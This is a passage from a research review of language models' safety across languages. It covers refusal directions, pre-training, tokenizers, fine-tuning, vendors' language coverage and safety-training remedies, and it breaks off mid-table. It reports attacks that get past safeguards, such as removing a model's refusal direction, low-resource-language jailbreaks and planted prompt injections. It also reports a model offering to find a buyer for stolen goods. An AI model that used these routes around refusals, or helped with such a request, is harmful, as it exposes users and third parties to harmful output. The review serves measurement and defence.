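**Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik.** Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added three more and tested Qwen2.5 14B. WildGuard graded the responses. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse, before and after changes to the English direction, along with the silhouette scores:

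| | Unchanged | Direction removed | Direction added | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 99.8% | – | 0.36 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | 1% | 0.17 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | – | – | 0.09 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | 41% | 0.05 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | 43% | 0.07 |

Here the silhouette score does fall as compliance rises, which supports the weak-separation explanation better than the original study's figures do. The English direction also had some effect in every language where Ivanova tried it. Adding it more than halved compliance in Bashkir and Tajik, but without results for harmless prompts, it is unclear whether the model became safer or just refused more of everything.

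Ivanova also calculated refusal directions from the new languages and removed them. The Belarusian direction worked almost as well as the English one. Removing the Bashkir direction raised English compliance only from 4.9% to 5.9%. The model complies with nearly nine in ten Bashkir requests, which leaves few refusals to calculate a direction from, so the result may be mostly noise.

The paper concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably affect refusal in any language, but its results for Tajik are less clear-cut. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian and from 4.9% to 33.2% in English. These increases are smaller than those from removing the English direction.

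Comparing every language at a layer that suits English could also make the others look more different from English than they are. Ivanova took all the directions from layer 30, but the Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at around layers 20 to 25.

**Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili.** Oppong and colleagues present the strongest challenge to a shared direction. They built a dataset called LoDNA by translating Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of risky questions, into four African languages. Native speakers corrected the translations and wrote a second version of each question in more natural local terms.

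For each language, the team subtracted the average activations on safe prompts from the average on harmful ones, and measured how much of the English difference $r_{\text{en}}$ remained in the new difference $r_\ell$:

$$\text{retained} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%$$

In the invented example above, the English difference is (3, 4) and the Yoruba difference is (2, 2), so Yoruba retains 14/25, or 56%. The real figures for the literal translations were much lower:

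| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

The localised versions changed these figures by about three points at most. Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models encode the concepts but don't route them to the safety mechanism.

A low positive figure can be consistent with a high AUC, because a small gap between the averages is enough to separate the groups if scores within each group vary very little. The negative figures are harder to reconcile with a high AUC, because they mean harmful prompts scored lower than safe ones on average. Aziz and colleagues found AUCs far above chance in Amharic and Swahili for the same Llama and Qwen models. They read Qwen at layer 15, while Oppong and colleagues used layer 16.

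The conflict most likely comes from the safe prompts, which Oppong and colleagues took from different sources for English and the African languages. The safe Twi texts came from a collection of parallel English and Twi sentences. The Twi difference therefore includes everything that distinguishes a question from an ordinary sentence, while the English difference reflects some other mismatch. The two differences could point in unrelated directions even if the model represented harm identically in both languages. Translating one set of safe prompts into all five languages would remove this problem. Until then, the figures under 10% are poor evidence that models' representations of harm fail to transfer between languages.

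It is hard to judge from a response alone whether a model recognised a request as harmful. For example, Mistral answered a Swahili request for help selling stolen goods by offering to find a buyer. The paper's main text cites this as a case where the model clearly understood the intent and failed only to refuse, but the appendix note on the same response reads "limited understanding".

### Small open models and frontier models

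All the multilingual tests in this section used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, because researchers need access to the activations. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in models with up to 72 billion parameters, so the basic mechanism isn't limited to that size range. But they did not compare languages, and a larger model could have the same mechanism with a different weak point.

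Size also seems to matter less than how a developer trains the model. WildGuard measured compliance in Yoruba at about 74% for Qwen2.5 7B and 61.5% for the 14B version, a modest improvement. Gemma 2 9B is much closer in size to Qwen2.5 7B, but it refused 70% of harmful prompts in low-resource languages, while Qwen refused only 29%. A threshold that works for one small model can make another worse, as it did for Llama, so we can't predict the failure rate or the right threshold for a frontier model from these studies.

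These findings suggest that recognition of harmful requests should improve as a model learns more Amharic or Yoruba, because recognition depends on understanding the language. Refusals may not improve as much. A frontier model with excellent Yoruba could still give harmful requests in that language harmfulness scores below the threshold for refusal.

Only the developers of a closed model can check whether it failed to refuse a harmful request because it did not detect the harm. Some already have the tools, such as the probe that Anthropic uses to screen conversations. They could test this by running such a probe on harmful and harmless requests with similar wording, written by native speakers of each language.

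## Studies of training data and tokenizers

Researchers often group together three reasons why a model might fail to refuse harmful requests in Hausa. The model may have read too little Hausa in pre-training, or it may have seen too few examples of refusals in Hausa. Its tokenizer may also split Hausa into so many pieces that the model handles the language badly. A language with little text on the web usually has all three problems, so comparing Hausa with English can't separate them. An experiment that changes one thing at a time can, because each explanation predicts different results:

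| Main problem | Ordinary tasks in the language | Adding safety examples | Adding ordinary text | Changing only the tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little pre-training text | Poor | Helps little | Helps a lot | Helps little |
| Little safety data | Good | Helps a lot | Helps little | Helps little |
| Tokenizer splits too much | Poor or mixed | Helps little | Helps somewhat | Helps a lot |

The problems can also compound. An example of a refusal in Hausa teaches a model very little if the model can barely read Hausa.

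### Equal safety data, unequal results

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, tried to separate the effects of pre-training from those of safety training. They started with a version of Llama 2 7B that had no safety training. They then machine-translated a set of human preferences between pairs of responses, so that five high-resource languages (including English) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu) had equal amounts of safety data.

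They first used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce good responses. They then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model scores responses and the language model learns to earn higher scores. For comparison, they tested Meta's own chat version of Llama 2. In this table, a response is relevant if it either refuses or helps, and the harmful rate is the share of relevant responses that are harmful:

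| | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Relevant, high-resource | Relevant, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% | 33.0% | 24.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| RLHF added | 66.0% | 78.0% | 33.8% | 23.6% |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 90.8% | 36.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the harmful rate by 20 points in high-resource languages and 10 points in low-resource ones. (The paper reports 23 points for the high-resource group because it subtracts that group's final rate from the low-resource group's starting rate.) Adding RLHF made the results worse in both groups. The reward model scored the better of two responses higher 63% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49% of the time in low-resource ones, so in Hausa or Igbo the language model was learning from nearly random scores.

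Shen and colleagues attribute weaker safety in low-resource languages to pre-training, which included too little text in those languages for the model to learn from the safety examples. High- and low-resource languages started with similar rates of harmful responses, but a gap opened during safety training even though each language had the same amount of safety data. Fine-tuning on a single low-resource language did not help, even in that language.

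Their direct test gives this explanation little support. They repeated the supervised fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pre-training. The harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than before in both groups, so the gap stayed at 13.2 points. If little of ALMA's extra text was in languages such as Hausa or Igbo, the test is weak evidence for or against the explanation.

Poor translation could also explain the original result. The languages had equal numbers of examples, but a machine-translated example in Kamba may be much less accurate than one in Spanish. The model could then learn less from the Kamba examples, no matter how much Kamba its earlier training had included.

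The harmful rate is also misleading on its own because it leaves out irrelevant responses. Multiplying it by the share of relevant responses gives the approximate share of all requests that drew a harmful response. For Meta's chat version, this is about 32% in high-resource languages and 21% in low-resource ones, which reverses the gap. The model still refused far more often in high-resource languages, at roughly 58% of all requests compared with 16% in low-resource ones. Nearly two-thirds of its responses in low-resource languages were irrelevant, which suggests that it struggled with the languages in general, not only with safety.

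### Later evidence on pre-training and safety data

Comparing finished models can't show whether differences in safety across languages come from the base model or from safety training. *All Languages Matter* (2023), for example, reports that Llama 2's chat version was less safe than Vicuna, another open model, in English but safer in other languages. The paper attributes the advantage in other languages to Llama 2's stronger base model, since Vicuna was built on the first Llama. But the two models also had different safety training, which could equally explain the result.

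The review by Lemofouet and colleagues cites Verma and Bharadwaj (2025), who found that safety-related features cluster around high-resource languages inside models, as the pre-training explanation would predict. It also describes several methods that improve safety in low-resource languages without further pre-training. These are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the argument, that safety training can't help until the model has been pre-trained on more text. Lemofouet and colleagues still expect these methods to bring only marginal gains in African languages that pre-training covers poorly.

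The results better support a more moderate claim, that pre-training limits how much a model can gain from safety data. For example, AfriqueQwen3.5 4B became much safer in African languages when Azime and colleagues fine-tuned it on good responses. It came from a family of models already adapted to African languages, so it could presumably learn from the examples. Llama 2 had not been adapted in this way to Igbo or Kamba. Some models also distinguish harmful from harmless requests but still fail to refuse the harmful ones, which suggests that a lack of pre-training text is not always the problem.

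### Fine-tuning on a new language

Developers often adapt a finished model to another language by fine-tuning it on text in that language. In *Tongue-Tied*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) found that this can weaken a model's refusals even when the data is harmless. They translated 52,000 everyday instructions and responses into Newari, a language of Nepal with very little digital text, and used the translations to fine-tune a small Llama 3 model.

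They also invented two languages that the model could not have seen before. One reverses each Newari word, and the other replaces the letters of English with letters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Two further models trained partly on translations between English and the new language. The researchers then sent each model 100 harmful requests in English and in its new language, with GPT-4o as the judge. These are the numbers of unsafe responses:

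| Fine-tuning data | English requests | New-language requests |
|---|---|---|
| Newari | 32 | 44 |
| Reversed Newari | 28 | 65 |
| English in Devanagari letters | 32 | 59 |
| Newari with translation pairs | 44 | 49 |
| Reversed Newari with translation pairs | 42 | 67 |

Before fine-tuning, the model could not recognise any of the three languages. After fine-tuning, it could respond in them, but its refusals did not fully transfer to them. This fits the explanation that safety data was missing.

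The English results are harder to interpret because fine-tuning on harmless English data can also weaken refusals, as earlier researchers had found. Without the model's unsafe rate before fine-tuning, or a version fine-tuned on the same instructions in English, we can't tell how much of the harm came from the new language.

Upadhayay and Behzadan suggest that responses become unsafe when the model's late layers favour the new language over English. The model did give English tokens more probability when its responses were safe. However, adding translation pairs raised both the probability of English and the number of unsafe responses, so favouring English isn't enough to make a model safe.

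Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, included both of the missing comparisons. They wrote 1,000 harmless exchanges with the help of a language model and translated them from English into eight languages. They then fine-tuned six small models on each version and tested them with 440 harmful requests. The table gives the share of English requests with which three of the models complied:

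| | Before | After English | After Portuguese | After Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

Most of the damage to Gemma's refusals also occurred with English data, so language had little to do with it. Language mattered much more for Llama, whose compliance rose by 4 points with English data and by 16 with Hindi data. Qwen complied with fewer requests, both harmful and harmless, which suggests that fine-tuning had damaged the model in general.

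Testing only in English could miss a rise in compliance with harmful requests after fine-tuning. Gemma 3 4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese after Portuguese fine-tuning, but its compliance in English barely changed after English fine-tuning.

Hawkins and colleagues found no significant evidence in any model that fine-tuning increased compliance with harmful requests more in lower-resource languages. Such a pattern would be expected if scarce pre-training text made refusals fragile. In Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B, compliance rose more in higher-resource languages when the requests were in the language used for fine-tuning. Each correlation covers only nine languages, all of which the models' developers advertise as supported, so the results may not extend to unsupported languages such as Newari.

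Fine-tuning also changes how a model writes, which may cause the grader to make errors. To check for this, *Lost in Refusal* (2026) compares a safety classifier's labels with human labels and tests whether the classifier reacts to fine-tuned models' answers to harmless prompts.

### How a tokenizer splits a sentence

Most tokenizers start with bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte and a Telugu character takes three. "Drink water" is therefore 11 bytes long, including the space, while a Telugu translation, "నీరు తాగండి", is 31.

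To build a tokenizer's vocabulary, a program goes through a large sample of text and repeatedly joins the most common pair of neighbouring pieces into a new token. It stops when the vocabulary reaches a set size, often more than 100,000 tokens. "Water" is common enough in English text to become a single token.

The Telugu word for water, "నీరు", starts as 12 bytes. If the sample used to train a tokenizer has plenty of Telugu, the training program may join these bytes into a single token. With less Telugu, it may only join them into four tokens, one for each of the word's characters (two consonants and two vowel signs). With no Telugu, the word could remain 12 separate tokens.

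Talokar and colleagues measured token ratios for the messages that STING, their automated attacker, sent to agents. They also used a separate model to score how similar in meaning each message was to the English message for the same step:

| | Token ratio | Similarity to English |
|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 4.97 | 0.51 |
| Hindi | 2.94 | 0.70 |
| Urdu | 2.32 | 0.66 |
| Ukrainian | 1.85 | 0.73 |
| French | 1.32 | 0.75 |
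| Chinese | 0.98 | 0.73 |

The attacker wrote its messages separately in each language, so a high ratio may reflect a longer message as well as the tokenizer.

Talokar and colleagues report a correlation of −0.94 between token ratio and similarity, but it depends heavily on Telugu. Across the other five languages, the correlation is about −0.66, which could easily be chance with so few points. The result is therefore not strong evidence that splitting a language into more tokens distorts its meaning.

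Even a reliable correlation would not show that the tokenizer was the cause, because Telugu also has less training text than French or Chinese. That shortage could raise the token ratio, worsen the attacker's Telugu and make the similarity model less accurate in Telugu.

Lower similarity also did not clearly make attacks more successful. STING succeeded against Qwen3-Next on 80% of tasks in Telugu and 85% in English. The Telugu and English rates were 49% and 44% for GPT-5.1, and 61% and 60% for Gemini 3 Flash. The agents also handled harmless tasks about equally well in both languages. At least in these models, agents can therefore perform well and show no clear loss of safety despite a token ratio of nearly five.

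### Long documents and small detectors

A high token ratio can affect even a detector that interprets the language perfectly. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector processes text in 512-token windows and wrongly flags 1% of harmless windows. The system flags a document if the detector flags any window in it.

A document of 1,000 English tokens needs two windows. In a language with a token ratio of 4, the same document takes 4,000 tokens and needs eight. If errors in different windows are independent, the shares of harmless documents that the system flags are

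$$\text{English: } 1 - 0.99^2 \approx 2.0\%$$

$$\text{Other language: } 1 - 0.99^8 \approx 7.7\%$$

The second group of speakers would face nearly four times as many false alarms, although the detector is equally accurate on each window. Errors within one document probably tend to occur together, which would make the difference smaller.

The operator would need a false-positive rate of about 0.25% per window to bring the second rate back down to 2%. Raising the threshold to reach that rate would also make the detector miss more attacks in that language. Scanning only the first window would avoid the extra false alarms, but the detector would cover about half of the English document and only an eighth of the other.

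Longer token sequences also make it more likely that a window boundary splits an attack. In a long document, an injection of 100 tokens at a random position crosses a boundary about 19% of the time, and one of 400 tokens does so about 78% of the time. Overlapping windows would reduce this problem but add more windows in which a false alarm could occur.

### Changing the tokenizer and keeping the data

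Lemofouet and colleagues name fragmented tokenization as a reason for unreliable refusals, but cite no controlled test of this. Aswal and Jaiswal also blame tokenizers for the failures they found with respelled requests. But respelling a word both changes its tokens and makes it less familiar to the model, so their test can't separate the two effects.

In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) ran the kind of controlled experiment this question needs, but they did not measure safety. They compared 54 tokenizers by training a 1.27-billion-parameter model with each. In the main comparison, the models had the same design, training corpus and token budget. They measured how well each model predicted text in 31 languages, in bits per byte (lower is better).

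The tokenizer affected performance in every language, more so in those with less training text. Building it from English text alone did more damage than any other single change tested. This supports part of the tokenizer explanation, since a poor tokenizer can make a model worse at a language even when the training data stays the same.

But giving low-resource languages more of the vocabulary did not fix the problem. In one test, Meister and colleagues trained the tokenizer on the most text from the languages that had the least text in the model's training data. Tamil received the largest share, and its score worsened by 0.267 bits per byte, more than any other language's. They suspect that the model had too little Tamil text to learn how to use the extra tokens. When they avoided repeating training text, Tamil's score still worsened, but only by 0.14 bits per byte.

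The number of tokens also seems less important than the token ratio suggests. Tokenizers that needed fewer tokens for a language generally led to better predictions in it, but they also fit more text into the same token budget. The benefit of using fewer tokens was statistically significant under only one of four adjustments for this difference.

No known study varies the tokenizer, keeps the training data fixed and measures refusals or the accuracy of a safety classifier. The idea that tokenizers weaken refusals is therefore plausible but untested, and has less support than either of the data-based explanations. Meister and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could give every model the same safety training and compare refusals. The models are small and may follow instructions too poorly for a useful test, in which case researchers would need to repeat the experiment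 with larger models.

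## Surveys and developers' records of which languages are tested

Researchers can only find a safety gap in a language that somebody has tested. Reviews of published papers show how unevenly researchers have tested different languages, and developers' own documents show which languages they tested before release. These records measure how much is known about each language, but a product may protect speakers of a language well even if nobody has tested it in that language.

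### English in safety research

Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, counted the languages in safety papers from 2020 to 2024. They searched the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society for language technology, for abstracts containing "safe" or "safety". They found nearly 300 papers and discarded 28% as unrelated to the safety of language models. The yearly counts for the rest add up to 218. Two of the team, Yong and Bach, had also worked on the GPT-4 study that produced the 79% figure.

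The researchers coded each paper by topic and language. When a paper did not name its languages, they checked which languages were in its datasets. On samples of 20 papers, pairs of coders agreed well about whether a paper covered any language besides English (an average kappa of 0.81).

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-only papers | 6 | 8 | 11 | 26 | 118 |
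| Papers covering other languages | 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 35 |
| Share covering other languages | 14% | 27% | 15% | 24% | 23% |

Yong and colleagues conclude that the language gap is growing, and in absolute terms it is. English-only papers outnumbered the others by five in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. But the counts don't support their claim that the growth was disproportionately in English-only work. Both groups grew more than fourfold between 2023 and 2024, so the share covering other languages hardly changed. The counts before 2023 are too small to show a trend.

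English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the next most studied language. Most other languages appeared mainly in studies that covered many languages at once. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in only one paper, alongside about 30 other languages. A study that broad can compare scores across languages but can't examine the harms particular to one language in much depth. The imbalance was largest in work on jailbreaks and alignment, the topics closest to refusal training.

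About half of the English-only papers (50.6%) never name the language they studied, while every paper on other languages names them. A reader who learns that a classifier catches 95% of harmful prompts may therefore have to inspect the dataset to find out that all the prompts were in English. The conferences' submission system already lets researchers record the languages they studied, and Yong and colleagues suggest that the organisers make that field public as an easy remedy.

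The search method could have biased the counts in either direction. The team chose these conferences because it considered them more linguistically diverse than the big machine-learning conferences, so the wider field may depend even more on English. But a paper on hate speech in Arabic might not use the word "safety", and the search would then have missed it. The counts also stop in 2024, before most of the multilingual tests of 2025 and 2026.

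### African languages in a 2026 review

Lemofouet and colleagues looked specifically for safety research on low-resource languages. Their search of three databases used terms such as "multilingual" and "low-resource languages", and also named Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Amharic. It returned about 1,500 papers, which they reduced to 50 in these steps:

1. Removing duplicates left 1,300.
2. A script that checked dates and keywords left 242.
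3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each paper's title, abstract and publication details, and kept 70.
4. The researchers reviewed those and kept 50.

The review's search terms included four African languages, but it describes only three African benchmarks (LSR, UbuntuGuard and Uhura, which mainly tests truthfulness), compared with at least seven for South and Southeast Asia. It doesn't include AfriGuard or TukaBench, both from 2026, so its count of African benchmarks is already too low.

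Claude screened papers using only their abstracts, so it could have rejected relevant ones. The abstract of a paper covering 20 languages may not mention Hausa, for example. Lemofouet and colleagues report that they checked the papers Claude rejected and found none useful, but they describe this check in only half a sentence. The keyword script removed far more papers, over 1,000, and they describe no similar check for those.

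The review also required safety to be a paper's main topic, so it would exclude a paper about adapting a model to Igbo even if that paper contained a useful refusal test. Lemofouet and colleagues acknowledge that they included only papers written in English and may have missed work published locally.

### Supported languages and tested languages

Developers often state how many languages a safety product supports, but they use "supported" in different ways. It may mean only that the product accepts text in a language. A language has been tested if somebody has run labelled examples in it through the product and counted the errors.

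The catalogue entry for Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety* advertises support for more than 100 languages. On its product page, Microsoft says it specifically trained and tested the models in eight: Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish. The service can work in others, but "the quality might vary", and Microsoft tells customers to do their own testing. All eight are high-resource. Hindi, Arabic and Bengali are missing, although each has hundreds of millions of speakers.

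It is less clear whether the list still covers Prompt Shields, Microsoft's detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections. In October 2024, the Prompt Shields page listed the same eight languages for the detector, but by June 2026 Microsoft had a Prompt Shields page that didn't mention languages. The list probably still applies, because the detector is part of the same product as the content safety models.

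Amazon's cloud division, AWS, defines two levels of language coverage in *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. A "supported" language is one in which AWS has tested the models behind a filter, and an "optimized" language is one in which it has also tuned them. AWS warns that the filters "are ineffective with languages that aren't supported".

Language coverage depends on which filter and version a customer chooses. The language list for the standard version of AWS's filter for harmful content and prompt attacks has 84 entries, counting some languages twice because they have two scripts. AWS has tuned the filter for 17 of them. The classic version covers only English, French and Spanish.

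A separate filter lets customers describe topics that their assistant should avoid. Its standard version has 100 entries. The 16 extra ones include Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Scots Gaelic, Shona, Somali, Xhosa, Zulu, and Hindi written in Latin letters. An AWS customer can have a tested filter for forbidden topics in Zulu but no tested one for jailbreaks or injections in that language. Zulu and Scots Gaelic were the two languages in which GPT-4 gave the most harmful responses in 2023.

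AWS lists many more languages than Microsoft, but that doesn't show that its filters work better. AWS's page gives no error rates, so the list could include languages in which the filters did poorly. Microsoft may also have run informal tests in languages it doesn't name.

A test of general language ability can't replace a multilingual safety test. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives its open safety classifiers' results on a knowledge exam professionally translated into 14 languages. The classifiers did as well as the general-purpose models they were based on, but OpenAI cautions that the exam does not directly assess how well they classify content under a written policy.

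UbuntuGuard later tested that ability. When both the rules and the conversations were in African languages, the larger classifier scored well below its general-purpose counterpart at classification, even though their exam scores were equal.

### System cards

Developers often release a model with a system card, a report on its abilities and safety tests. Yong and colleagues examined the reports for leading models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. Of the 20 models that had reports and supported many languages, only five had reports describing both safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards) in several languages.

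More recent cards differ in how much they reveal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, names seven languages for its single-message refusal tests: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. None is low-resource. The tests cover 16 kinds of harm and include harmless requests on sensitive subjects. These are the results for Fable 5.1:

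| | Model alone | With the instructions used on Claude's website |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests handled safely | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 0.34% |

Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so the results reflect the model's own training. The card also describes separate tests with longer conversations but doesn't list their languages.

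Each figure in the table combines all seven languages, which can hide a weakness in one of them. For example, if each language had the same number of harmful requests and the model alone handled 97% of them safely in six languages, an overall rate of 94.67% would mean a rate of only about 81% in the seventh. Nothing in the card suggests that this happened, and Anthropic attributes most of the difference between this result and that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, to requests about illegal drugs. But readers can't rule out a weak language without separate scores.

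Yong and colleagues show that a model's average safety score can hide a much lower score in one language. They took published scores from *All Languages Matter* and reported each model's worst language alongside its average. Vicuna averaged 69.3 out of 100 across ten languages but scored 18.4 in Bengali. ChatGPT had the highest average, 85.6, but its lowest score was 62.6. Google's PaLM 2 averaged 82.2, and its lowest score was 70.1. A buyer who compared only the averages would choose ChatGPT, even if most of the buyer's users spoke Bengali.

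OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't name any languages in its sections on refusals, jailbreaks and prompt injection. It reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in an internal test, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario succeeded 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0%.

OpenAI built some of its refusal tests from real conversations, which probably include many languages, so it may have tested in languages other than English without naming them. But without those names, a Swahili speaker can't tell whether any of these improvements apply to Swahili.

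The lists from Microsoft, AWS and Anthropic can be compared for individual languages. A dash means that the language is not on the list:

| | Microsoft, content safety | AWS, prompt attacks | AWS, forbidden topics | Anthropic, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Trained and tested | Tuned and tested | Tuned and tested | Tested |
| Japanese | Trained and tested | Tuned and tested | Tuned and tested | – |
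| Hindi | – | Tuned and tested | Tuned and tested | Tested |
| Bengali | – | Tested | Tested | – |
| Swahili | – | Tested | Tested | – |
| Hausa | – | – | Tested | – |
| Zulu | – | – | Tested | – |
| Yoruba | – | – | – | – |

The AWS columns refer to the standard versions. A company could combine a model with a cloud provider's filters to get several layers of defence. On these lists, it would find a stated test for each layer in English but none in Yoruba, so in Yoruba it could not tell whether a second layer was catching what the first one missed.

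### Tests by outsiders

Independent tests fill some of these gaps. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) covers seven models from several developers and includes tests in 18 languages, more than twice the number Anthropic lists for its refusal tests.

Governments have also begun to work on the problem. Vij and colleagues describe a joint test in ten languages, which AI safety institutes and similar bodies ran to develop a common method for multilingual safety tests and to compare an LLM judge with human annotators. The test covered only two open-weight models, so it is more useful as a template for other testers than as a record of how safe current products are.

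Tests of prompt injection by outside researchers are much more limited. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 computing tasks, such as fixing bugs and organising files, with 56 attacks planted in material the agent might read. Without added defences, the attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average. The researchers state that all the tasks, attacks and judge instructions were in English, and that they have not studied injections across languages.

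This also limits what the benchmark can show about defences. On a set of especially effective attacks, telling the agent to ignore outside instructions cut the success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, while filtering with Llama Guard only reduced it to 44.0%. The warning and the attacks were both in English, so *INFUSE* provides no evidence on whether the warning would work as well against an injection in Bengali.

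Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which half of the English-only papers in the 2025 review do not. However, their table comparing *INFUSE* with five earlier benchmarks has no column for language, whereas the comparison Chen and colleagues published with BrowseSafe++ does.

### How a missing test leaves a risk unmeasured

A test puts a limit on how bad a defence is likely to be. Suppose that a detector catches every one of $n$ attacks in a language. Its true miss rate $p$ could still be above zero, since it may have been lucky. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ that satisfies

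$$(1-p)^n = 0.05,$$

which is roughly $3/n$. After 300 attacks with no misses, the true miss rate is probably below 1%. After 30, it could be as high as 10%. With no attacks at all, there is no limit, and the detector could miss anything from none to all of them. An untested language therefore has an unknown risk, which is different from a high one.

A developer may not discover the problem after release either, because records of attacks often come from the same detector. As with the live websites in BrowseSafe++, attacks in a language the detector handles poorly may be missing from those records. A developer who uses them to choose which language to test next could then overlook the one that most needs testing.

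User complaints are another possible warning sign, but they mostly reveal false alarms, because users notice when their harmless questions are blocked but may never notice a successful injection.

Microsoft and AWS tell customers to test the languages they plan to use. For a useful test, a clinic that wants an assistant in Hausa would need Hausa speakers to write and label several hundred each of harmful requests, harmless medical questions and documents with planted instructions. A large company could afford this more easily than the clinic, and a cloud provider could do it once for all its customers. Customers who test privately may repeat each other's work, and nobody else learns the results.

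## Trials of retraining and steering the model

A developer who finds that a model refuses harmful requests unreliably in Swahili can change the model or add defences around it. Methods for changing the model differ mainly in the data they need. Some need safety examples in Swahili, some need the same requests in both English and Swahili, and a few need no Swahili data.

A lower attack success rate in the training languages is only weak evidence that a remedy works. A good trial would also cover languages left out of training, harmless requests, mixed-language text, attackers who adapt to the changed model, and models of different sizes.

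### Training on examples in each language

Deng and colleagues proposed an early remedy, Self-Defence, alongside their 2023 tests. It automatically generates training data in several languages, combining safety examples with ordinary tasks, and fine-tunes the model on them. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, tried it on a newer model, Qwen3-8B, where it made little difference. The attack success rate on MultiJail fell from 12.7% to 11.4% in Arabic, which was in the training data. It also fell in Italian, from 14.0% to 12.4%, but rose in Vietnamese, from 10.5% to 12.4%. Neither of those languages was in the training data.

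In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested how many languages the training data needs to include. They had language models write harmful requests in 12 European languages, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. Their dataset, RefusEU, has 2,889 training requests and 1,400 test requests per language. They trained models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better of two answers more probable relative to the worse one.

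The researchers started with versions of Llama that no longer refused requests because their refusal direction had been removed. The table gives attack success rates before and after training. The larger languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the smaller are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| | 8B, larger languages | 8B, smaller languages | 70B, larger languages | 70B, smaller languages |
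|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's original model | 2.0% | 18.5% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Refusals removed | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| Trained on English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Trained on all 12 languages | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English data alone is not enough. The 70B results support this, since the rate in Slovenian was 19.8% after English-only training, worse than the original model's 7.4%. But training on all 12 languages also used 12 times as many examples, which could explain part of its advantage.

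For the 8B model, by contrast, balanced training on all 12 languages gave the highest average rate of the four main training mixtures (3.5%, compared with 2.5% for English only). NASK, the Polish research institute where two of the three researchers work, incorrectly states in its summary that balanced training gave the lowest rate for both models. However, English-only training also made the 8B model answer in the user's language much less often, with the share of such answers falling by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English counts as safe, but it may be useless to a Slovak speaker.

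Scores on a multilingual knowledge exam hardly changed. Training on all 12 languages lowered the average from 52.4 to 52.0 for the 8B model and from 73.0 to 72.7 for the 70B model. But RefusEU contains only harmful requests, and the preferred answer is always a refusal, so a model trained on it could learn to refuse harmless requests too. A multiple-choice exam might not reveal that.

*How I Aligned Your Model* reports a broader trial that does include harmless requests. Its training set, MSafeTemp, starts with 2,000 harmful requests in English. A language model replaces the harmful words with blanks, translates the rest into 43 other languages, and fills the blanks with either harmful or harmless terms. The model being trained therefore sees similar wording in requests it should refuse and requests it should answer. Training has two stages, ordinary fine-tuning and then DPO on pairs that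 include the model's own answers. These are the results before and after both stages, with the first two columns averaged over languages other than English:

| | Attack success | Harmless requests refused | Knowledge exam | Maths test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
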